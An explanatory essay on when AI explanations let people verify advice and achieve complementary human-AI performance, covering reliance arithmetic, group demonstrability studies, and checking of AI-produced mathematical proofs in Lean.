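# Verifiability of AI advice as a condition for complementary human-AI performance

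## Background: AI advice, team performance and what checking an answer means

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist might read a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot, or a loan officer might see a predicted risk of default beside an application. Some organisations want this arrangement simply because it keeps a person responsible for the result. Many advocates also hope that the person and the AI will do better together than either would alone. People and AI systems often make different mistakes, so a person who caught the AI's errors and accepted its good answers ought to achieve this.

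Researchers call that result complementary performance, or complementarity: the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. It is hard to achieve, and researchers still disagree about why. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers one possible reason, arguing that an AI's explanations produce complementarity only to the extent that they let the person verify its recommendation.

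### Beating the person is easier than beating both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a medium to large effect, but the combination did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. The combination was 0.53 ahead of the person alone and, in the 171 comparisons that allowed the test, 0.35 behind the better of the two. Results vary enormously around these averages, so the averages predict little about any single task.

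The 2024 analysis describes two tasks that show how much results can vary. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake got 55% right alone and 69% with advice from an AI that scored 73%, so the advice helped them, but the AI alone did better. On bird photographs, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice, which is complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. That is a guess, and the two tasks differ in other ways, including how much of the answer a person can see in the material.

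Complementarity also has limits as a measure of team performance. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, formalise it as a yes-or-no property that holds when the team's error over a set of cases is smaller than the smaller of the two individual errors. Nobody can observe this when making a decision, because computing it requires the correct answers. Two poor performers can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. A one-point gain that doubled everyone's working time would also count the same as a large gain with no drawbacks.

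### Checking an answer, and two kinds of explanation

Verification means finding out whether a proposed answer is correct. It differs from judging how far to trust the source. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) points out that trust is an attitude to a whole system that develops over time. A person can trust a system highly on an occasion when it is wrong. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a given person can verify a given answer with the material at hand. It comes in degrees and depends on the person as much as on the task. For example, someone who reads both English and Spanish can check a short translation between them in seconds, while someone who reads only English has to decide whether to believe it.

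An explanation may or may not help a person check an AI's answer. Fok and Weld give two everyday cases that look almost identical on the screen. In one, the question is where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia-style biography that gives Ulm as his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence, provided the biography is reliable. This is an evidence-bearing explanation, meaning it contains material the reader can check without trusting the AI.

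In the other case, the AI classifies a film review as positive or negative. It answers "positive" and highlights the words that most influenced its answer. The answer is wrong, because the review opens with delight at the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighted praise would still seem a credible reason for the answer. This is a rationale-only explanation, which gives the AI's reasons or the most influential inputs but doesn't show whether the answer is correct. The reader can check the answer by reading the whole review, but then the highlights have saved no work.

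### The arithmetic of advice

A person with an AI adviser can accept wrong advice (overreliance) or reject right advice (underreliance). How much each harms performance depends on how often the AI is right.

Let a be the probability that the AI is right. Let q1 be the probability that the person's final answer is right when the AI is right, and q0 the probability that it is right when the AI is wrong. (Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use the same two symbols in measuring how well people oversee AI.) Then:

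**team accuracy = a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0**

The AI alone scores a. Subtract that from the team's score, and the team beats the AI only if:

**(1 − a)·q0 > a·(1 − q1)**

The left side is the share of all decisions in which the person corrects an AI error, and the right side is the share in which the person discards a correct answer. For complementarity, the team must also beat the person's unaided score. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) set out the same two requirements in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They prove that meeting them depends on one party's ability to identify and correct the other's errors, and their proof assumes no particular model of how either reaches a judgement.

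The table covers 100 decisions made by a person who is right 75% of the time alone, with advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, under four kinds of behaviour. The first row assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's.

| The person | q1 | q0 | AI errors put right | Correct answers thrown away | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the AI | 0.75 | 0.75 | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
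| accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| corrects some errors | 0.95 | 0.30 | 6 | 4 | 0.82 |
| accepts nearly everything | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.794 |

The person who corrects some errors achieves complementarity, scoring 0.82 with the AI's advice, compared with 0.80 for the AI alone and 0.75 for the person alone. The person who accepts nearly everything scores 0.794, which falls short of complementarity and is slightly worse than accepting every recommendation unread. Because that score is still 4.4 points better than the person's unaided score, researchers who never measured the AI alone would report a success, even though nearly all of the improvement comes from deferring to a better AI.

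The table also shows that a more accurate AI leaves less room for a person to help. When the AI is right 80% of the time, rejecting 1% of its good advice cancels the benefit of correcting 4% of its bad advice. At 95% accuracy, it cancels the benefit of correcting 19%. A person who cannot tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice should probably not override it.

Schoeffer and colleagues analyse yes-or-no decisions by a person who accepts AI recommendations at random. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person accepts 70% of its recommendations, their expected accuracy is 58%. It rises to 66% if they accept 90%, and to 70% if they accept them all. Accuracy has then risen by twelve points, even though the person is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. An explanation that only made people more compliant would produce the same rise. In the 2026 meta-analysis,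 Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over the person alone when the AI outperformed the person, and also when it gave an explanation. Deference would produce both patterns, but these comparisons were exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain them.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while the person becomes less likely to be right when the AI is wrong. Suppose the person in the first row starts taking advice, and q1 rises from 0.75 to 0.90 while q0 falls from 0.75 to 0.15. Overall accuracy is 0.75 before and after, but the person used to be right on 15 of the AI's 20 errors and is now right on 3. Shi and colleagues call the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong the opportunity, and the share where the AI is right and the person is wrong the risk. The opportunity limits how much accuracy can be gained by choosing between the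 two answers. Someone who always knew which one to pick would score 0.95 with the unadvised person's answers, but only 0.83 with the advised person's.

This lets us state the case for checkable explanations numerically. A persuasive rationale makes people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong, so q1 goes up and q0 goes down. Material that a person can check could raise both.

### Grading reliance by outcome and by strategy

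Many researchers aim for "appropriate reliance" instead of complementarity, but they disagree on what the term means. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers and found three competing schemes for classifying reliance. The schemes differ even on simple cases, such as when a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong. The oldest scheme counts this as overreliance, while a newer one excludes it because the person and the AI may have made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis also do not call reliance appropriate when a person follows a more accurate AI on every item, however good the resulting score, because that person is only complying.

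Fok and Weld draw a different distinction, between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance, the common definition, is appropriate if the person accepts the advice when it is correct and rejects it when it is incorrect. Fok and Weld object that this can be judged only in hindsight, and that identical behaviour can be judged appropriate in one case and inappropriate in another. For example, two loan applications have exactly the same details and the AI makes the same prediction for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI was appropriate only once. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the advice when the AI is expected to do better than the person would, and rejects it otherwise. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, a person who is unsure should follow the AI, and doing so is appropriate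 even on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong.

Grading by outcome also produces contradictory diagnoses, a problem that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed in published experiments and describe in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. If the decisions are yes-or-no, the person in the table who accepts nearly everything makes 19 of their 20.6 errors by accepting bad advice, which looks like overreliance. But the team also scores below the AI, and accepting still more advice would have raised the score, which looks like underreliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, then splitting the shortfall into two parts. The first comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom overall when the two disagree. The second comes from siding with it on the wrong occasions. Telling someone to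 trust the AI more or less can fix only the first part.

The best strategy depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only the two track records should always follow the party with the better one, and the team will then do only as well as that party. Complementarity requires knowledge of the case at hand. Fok and Weld give the example of an experienced photographer who leaves the camera on automatic exposure but overrides it in snow, where it tends to err. Verifying an answer goes further, because the person no longer has to estimate how likely the AI is to be right about it.

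Teams that verify the AI's answers perfectly can still score differently, as another of their examples shows. Avery and Blake each sort images into 1,000 possible classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell whether its answer is correct. They accept its correct answers and classify the other images themselves. In the formula, a is 0.10 and q1 is 1 for both, while q0 is 0.80 for Avery and 0.50 for Blake (assuming the images the AI gets wrong are no harder for them than the rest). Avery's team scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, and Blake's scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%.

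Both teams achieve complementarity, even though the AI is very inaccurate. Fok and Weld offer the example because both people have a nearly perfect record of outcome-graded reliance, yet their scores are 27 points apart. Strategy grading seems no better at separating them, since Avery and Blake both follow the best strategy available to them. They differ in what they do after a check fails. By checking, they learn when to discard the AI's answer, but on nine images out of ten they then have to find the right answer themselves.

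## Mathematics: how a correct answer convinces a group, and how AI proofs are checked

Psychologists studied a similar situation in human groups long before AI advisers existed. One person in a group working on a problem has the right answer, and the others have to decide whether to accept it. Whether they accept it depends largely on how well that person can show them that it is correct. Psychologists call this demonstrability. It is close to verifiability, but it also depends on the person presenting the answer.

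People can demonstrate answers more fully in mathematics than in any other field, and AI systems produced a good deal of new mathematics in 2026. A student can check some of it in minutes, but some is so long that only a computer can check it, and people still have work to do after the computer has finished.

### When one correct member is enough

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though most people first think it costs 10. Anyone in a group who sees this can convince the others in seconds. A 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat come to $1.10, but if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

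The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis, in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986), put problems like this at one end of a scale, as intellective tasks, which have an answer that someone can show to be correct. At the other end are judgmental tasks, such as choosing the best painting in a show, which have no correct answer. Many tasks fall in between.

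Two simple rules describe how groups handle intellective tasks. Under "truth wins", the group adopts the right answer if even one member has it. Under "truth-supported wins", a correct member also needs a supporter, so at least two people must have reached the right answer. The difference can be large. Suppose five people each have a 40% chance of solving a problem, independently of one another. At least one of them will solve it 92% of the time, but at least two will do so only 66% of the time. (Both figures are optimistic, since a problem that defeats one member will often defeat the others too.)

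The University of Oregon course notes *Group Problem Solving* give "truth-supported wins" as the general rule for tasks with correct answers, except insight puzzles, where the rule is "truth wins". Laughlin and Ellis expected "truth wins" to hold in mathematics too, because they considered it the field where answers are most demonstrable. In their research, adults solved mathematical problems better after group discussion. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) cites that result as one of several that "truth wins" describes best. Another involves a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 10% to 20% of people solve it alone, but in one experiment 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups.

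These groups may have been persuaded by good arguments, or they may just have followed whoever sounded most confident. To separate these explanations, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball problem and two similar problems, with no group discussion. After answering each problem, a student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice or expressions of confidence. Of the students who answered wrongly and then read an argument for the right answer, 45% switched to it. No student who answered correctly switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

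The students were in much the same position as someone with an AI adviser, since each read a written argument and decided alone. In the earlier formula's terms, right advice raised q1 and wrong advice left q0 unchanged, which is the result that advocates of checkable explanations hope for.

Confidence still matters when people talk face to face, and they do not always settle on the correct answer, even when the problem is easy. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and in some of those pairs both partners may have been wrong.

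### Four conditions for demonstrating an answer

Laughlin and Ellis proposed that an answer is demonstrable when four conditions hold:

1. The group agrees on a system for solving the problem, such as ordinary algebra.
2. There is enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem themselves know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
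4. The member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The bat-and-ball problem easily meets all of these conditions. But without the total price, nobody could settle it by argument. If the group included small children, they would be unable to follow the arithmetic. Someone who merely guessed 5 cents would be right but unable to explain why.

Group members who have the correct answer may also lack the motivation to demonstrate it. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few researchers have directly observed groups at work, so it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions. In their study, according to Trouche and colleagues, people who alone had the right answer but were not very confident tended to keep it to themselves.

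A group that adopts a correct answer whenever one of its members finds it can outperform its best member. If different members solve different problems, the group solves all of them. A person and an AI that make different mistakes could gain in the same way.

Groups have also beaten the best individuals within a single problem. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), people had to work out a code that matched ten letters to ten numbers. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. For example, if they proposed A + A and the answer was A, then A had to be 0. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials and proposed more complex equations than the best of the same number of people working alone. Groups of three did better than pairs,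 but a fourth or fifth member made no detectable difference. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three beat the best individuals at a puzzle of this kind.

A likely reason is that members could check each small deduction as someone made it, so a good idea from anyone became part of the group's solution. The "truth wins" principle would then apply to each step as well as the final answer. The result for pairs is less encouraging for a person working with one adviser, although an AI is hardly equivalent to a second student.

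Groups did less well when they had to infer a general rule from examples. Collins's *Group deliberation* describes the task, in which the rules concern playing cards and might be "8s only" or "even diamonds and odd hearts". *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at rejecting hypotheses that did not fit the evidence, but only the second best at proposing the correct rule.

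In this task, it is easier to demonstrate that a rule is wrong than that it is right. One card that breaks a proposed rule shows everyone that the rule is wrong, but a card that fits does not prove it right, because other rules fit the card too. A member with the correct rule therefore has no decisive way to prove it. If that member needs a supporter, one would expect roughly what was found, that groups match their second-best person.

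In a second experiment, Laughlin and colleagues gave the groups more time and let them compare five sets of hypotheses and evidence. The groups then matched the best individual on both halves. More evidence helps with the second condition and more time with the fourth, but the experiment changed both at once, so it does not show which mattered more.

### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

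In July 2026, an AI helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, with an answer that meets all four conditions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible close to that point, meaning that different inputs there have different outputs. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere is reversible everywhere, and another polynomial map can undo it.

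Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on July 20 that this is false for lists of three numbers. He had found a counterexample using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. His post on social media was so casual that its wording became the title of Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*. The mathematician Terence Tao set out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the inputs written as x, y and z, its three outputs are:

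- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has two things to check. First, the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for instance, the third coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map cannot be inverted, because the shared output could have come from any of the three points. Second, the Jacobian determinant is constant. Checking this takes more algebra, but every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2.

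Tao calls this an extremely quick verification, but finding the map is harder. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant one, and all of them have to vanish. The map's three polynomials have at most 120 coefficients each to adjust. Tao therefore thinks that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Computer scientists study a similar gap between finding and checking in NP problems. A maze is a smaller example, since it is easier to check a path drawn through it than to find one.

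The shared system is ordinary algebra, and the formula and its three points are all the information needed. A student who can differentiate polynomials can recognise the solution. Demonstrating it takes a few lines, and nobody has to argue. The demonstration doesn't depend on whether Fable is usually reliable or how it arrived at the map.

Tao could be certain from checking the counterexample that the conjecture was false, but the check did not explain why the counterexample works. He wrote his post partly to find that explanation, and in it he relates the map to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic that splits into three linear factors can arise from such a multiplication in three ways, which is where the three inputs come from. He still lacked a fully satisfying geometric reason for one step.

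### A proof too long to read

A counterexample is unusually easy to demonstrate because a single case disproves a general claim. The classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, is a theorem that a list is complete, which no number of examples can prove. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

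The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in a form a computer could check. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

The written proof hardly meets the third condition, because few people could follow all of it. Mathematicians who used the theorem mostly relied on specialists having checked their own parts. Axiom's project exposed some of the risk in this. Most of the problems it uncovered were small, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the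 theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Axiom's team proved it by another route.

Lean, the software that checked the new version, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Someone writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's language. A component called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. According to course notes from MIT, the kernel is the only part a user must trust, and everything else, including code from an AI, is "untrusted search". An AI can try many bad ideas on the way to a proof, and the kernel will reject any that do not work.

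Lean therefore largely meets the third condition, because a person who could never recognise a correct 43-million-line proof can run a program to check it. AI has made the fourth condition much easier to meet by reducing the enormous effort that writing a formal proof used to take. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives two examples. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

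### What Lean leaves for a person to check

Lean can certify that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version, which covers all "natural numbers", is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

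Lean accepts that statement as properly written, but it would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that was true would be more dangerous, because an AI could prove it and the user might mistake it for the intended theorem.

For Fermat's theorem, an expert can spot the problem by reading two lines. The formal statement of the classification is much harder to read because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, in a library of AI-written code. In November 2026, the mathematician behind Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. Someone still has to read those 5,600 lines, though that is far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

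Xena's other evidence for the statement is that Axiom's agents proved it. If a definition had left a real simple group off the list, the statement would have been false and no proof would have passed. This is good evidence that the list isn't missing any groups. It seems weaker as evidence that every entry belongs, since a wrong extra entry would make the claim of completeness easier to prove.

People can also mistake which theorem a proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that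 the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The formal proof can then be valid while the written one contains a mistake. They argue that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show how often translations go wrong.

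A reader who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean proof if the formal statement is right, but one who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it has to check that argument separately. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but humans still need to verify that the formal statements are faithful to the originals.

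The remaining risks lie in running the check, because a proof can be verifiable in principle while few people have the means to verify it. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

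The kernel can have bugs too. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check the same proof with several programs that are unlikely to share a bug. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that its checking method is consistent. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises users to decide how much to recheck a proof based on whether they wrote it themselves, got it from someone they trust, or got it from someone who might be trying to trick them.

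### How an AI adviser differs from a group member

In some ways an AI is a better advocate for a right answer than a person. It does not keep quiet for lack of confidence, as some of the correct members in Aramovich and Larson's groups did, and it can produce a demonstration that no human colleague would have time to write. But in an AI-advised decision, one person makes the final choice. There is no third member to notice a slip or support the right answer, and a second AI may share the first one's mistakes. If the person cannot recognise a correct solution, nobody else can make up for it.

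The quality of wrong arguments may matter even more. Human groups tend to settle on the correct answer partly because people who are right usually have better arguments. In the Paris experiment, the arguments for wrong answers came from people who had made the mistake themselves. One reasoned that the bat costs $1 and the total is $1.10, so the ball must cost 10 cents. A reader who has already solved the problem can see at once that this ignores the required difference in price. An AI can make a much more convincing case for a wrong answer, and one that looks careful. Three of the papers in OpenAI's October release, none of which included Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

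A fluent answer can mislead on simple questions too. A couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the Jacobian conjecture to be true or false. Claude politely corrected him, saying that no counterexample existed and the problem was still open, and offered to look into the matter if he had a source (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Cook knew this was wrong because he had seen the news. Anyone with the map could have shown the error in a few minutes of algebra, but a reader with only the reply would have had to decide whether to believe it.

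## The claim that explanations help only if they let people check the answer

Researchers had given people many kinds of AI explanation in the hope that they would catch more of the AI's errors, but few of the experiments had produced complementarity. To explain why, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks allow no easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives.

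Researchers can test the claim about explanations by changing the explanation while keeping the task the same. The claim about tasks is harder to test because tasks differ in many ways at once.

### Answers that are slow to find and quick to check

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate in the theory of computation. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, meaning a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, however long it takes to find. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

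Suppose someone wants to know whether any of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 38, 47, 59 and 66 add up to exactly 130. Searching by hand takes a while because there are 127 possible selections. But if an AI answers "yes" and gives 14, 31, 38 and 47 as its explanation, anyone can check the answer in seconds by adding them up, whether or not the AI is usually right. With 60 numbers, there are more than a billion billion selections, but checking such an explanation takes at most 59 additions.

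Many such checks can show whether a proposed solution works, but not that no solution exists. Suppose the AI offers 23, 47 and 59, which add up to 129. The person learns that this selection fails, but not whether another one works. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where a path drawn through a wall does not show that the maze has no way out. If the AI answers "no" to the number problem, nobody knows a general way to make that answer quick to check, so the person has to take it on trust or solve the problem alone.

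An explanation can also help if it leaves part of the checking to the person. Fok and Weld imagine a maze in which the AI highlights 90% of the path to the exit. The person still has to find the last stretch, but this is much easier than starting from the entrance, and they expect it could be enough for complementarity. Whether checking becomes easy enough that people will do it depends on what they know, how the screen presents the explanation and how willing they are to think hard. Some answers can't be checked with any amount of effort. For example, no explanation can verify a prediction that someone will commit another crime, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

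The comparison with NP is loose. Computers solve ordinary mazes easily, and only people find them tedious. A certificate can also be short by computer science standards and still be far too long for anyone to read. Fok and Weld's argument requires only that checking an answer take a particular person less effort than finding it.

### Faithful explanations and checkable ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. Some people consider faithfulness essential, because an inaccurate account seems deceptive.

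People often reach an answer by a hunch and work out a justification afterwards. The justification is unfaithful because it doesn't describe how they got the answer, but if it is a valid proof, a listener can still use it to check the answer. Similarly, an AI might guess the four numbers above and then describe a careful search that never happened, and a reader could still check that the numbers add up to 130. An explanation can also be faithful but useless for checking. A large linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a list of its weights is a perfectly faithful account of its reasoning, but nobody could use thousands of weights to check a recommendation.

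Even a short, faithful explanation can mislead. Suppose software reports lung cancer on a CT scan and highlights a dense spot in the lung. A doctor would look there too, but the spot could be a harmless scar. If it is, the plausible explanation makes the doctor more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this is common, in which case explanations that clearly expose an error would be rare.

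An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer. Fok and Weld mention a scan on which the software highlights an artefact outside the lung. The highlight is a reason to doubt the diagnosis, but the patient may still have cancer, in which case a doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of it has rejected a correct answer. A more careful doctor would ignore the software and read the scan from scratch, which avoids the mistake but saves no time. In the earlier formula, bad reasons for right answers lower q1, just as plausible reasons for wrong answers lower q0.

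The misplaced highlight is a warning only if it faithfully shows how the software made the diagnosis. So a person looking for flaws in the AI's reasoning needs a faithful explanation, but a person checking a certificate does not. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations help developers find faults in a model and, over many decisions, may help users learn what it can and cannot do.

### A prediction about a maze with three exits

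Fok and Weld make a prediction that would distinguish their theory from the view that any sensible explanation helps. In their example, a maze has one entrance and three exits, and the task is to find the exit with the shortest path from the entrance. If the AI names an exit and draws a path to it, they predict no complementarity, because the person can see that the path is valid but still has to work out how far away the other exits are. If the AI draws the shortest path to each exit, they predict complementarity. They offer both predictions as conjectures and did not test them.

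It would be a good experiment because the task, the recommended exit and the style of explanation would stay the same, and only how much people can check from the drawing would change. But even three paths may not be enough to show which exit is closest. Suppose they are 40, 47 and 52 squares long. In a maze without loops, there is only one direct route to each exit, so the person can be certain that the 40-square path is the shortest. In a maze with loops, the AI might have missed a 38-square route to one of the other exits, and a person who only compared the three drawings would not notice. An experimenter could use both kinds of maze to test whether people gain as much from an incomplete check as from a complete one.

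### The table of 29 study-task pairs

The main evidence for the theory is Fok and Weld's table of 29 study-task pairs, each a task from a published study. In 21 of them, the explanations neither enabled verification nor produced complementarity. In five, which Fok and Weld describe as tasks such as mazes, puzzles and factual questions, the explanations did both. In the remaining three, the team beat both the person and the AI, but it also did so without explanations, so the result cannot be attributed to them. Complementarity appeared in every pair where an explanation enabled verification.

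Leaving aside the three ambiguous pairs, complementarity occurred in all five verifiable pairs and in none of the other 21. If someone had labeled five of the 26 pairs verifiable at random, the chance of picking exactly the five successes would be 1 in 65,780, though the real odds are less extreme because pairs from the same study are not independent. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the match, but how Fok and Weld sorted the studies might explain some of it.

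They do not describe how they chose the studies or how they decided that an explanation "enables verification". That is understandable in a paper that mainly proposes a theory, but it makes the table a weak test. The text treats verifiability as a spectrum, but the table requires a yes or a no, so they had to choose a cutoff. They also knew the results, and when people have done well with an explanation, it is easy to find something in it that people could have checked.

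Suppose an AI predicts a person's income and, as an explanation, shows two similar people with their true incomes. These examples are evidence about the person's income, but they do not settle it. Someone who already knew whether the explanation had helped could reasonably classify it to fit the result, as partial verification if it had helped and as mere resemblance if it had not. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports that results for explanations of this sort vary. Raters who had not seen the results could classify the explanations more fairly. It would be better still to measure verifiability directly, by giving people answers with and without the explanation and recording how quickly and accurately they tell right answers from wrong ones.

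Fok and Weld also leave Chen and colleagues' own experiment out of their table, although their text cites it as a case where explanations exposed AI errors and produced complementarity. Including it would have broken the table's perfect match unless they counted its explanations as a form of verification.

The five successes also share other features. Mazes, puzzles and factual questions have definite answers, and the material provided is often enough to determine them. Many people could solve them alone with more time, so their errors may come more from haste than ignorance. Any of these features could make complementarity easier, and five cases are too few to separate their effects. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, cite a related criticism of the field: in some experiments on AI advice, even an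 ideal decision-maker could not have identified the right answer from the information provided. We can learn little about an explanation from a poor result in those experiments.

### Can an explanation help without settling the answer?

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decision theory to dispute Fok and Weld's theory. It argues that verifiability amounts to usefulness only if the explanation directly reveals the state, meaning the fact on which the right decision depends. An explanation can also help by correlating with that fact, which Fok and Weld's account leaves out.

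Explanations could help even if the person verifies none of the AI's answers. In a hypothetical example, an AI is right 80% of the time overall. Two thirds of its explanations look normal, and in those cases it is right 95% of the time. The other third look odd, and in those cases it is right only 50% of the time. A person who is right 75% of the time in both kinds of case follows the AI when the explanation looks normal and uses their own answer when it looks odd. The team's accuracy is ⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.75, or about 88%, which is higher than that of the person or the AI alone.

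Fok and Weld discuss several kinds of information that a person could use to estimate whether the AI is right. For example, someone who knows that an AI hardly ever raises a false alarm can accept its alarms and examine only the cases it clears. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation could add to this information, but argue that it rarely does unless it helps people check the answer. Strictly speaking, then, their claim that explanations help "only" through verification is too strong. The remaining dispute is about how often explanations contain useful warning signs and whether people can read them.

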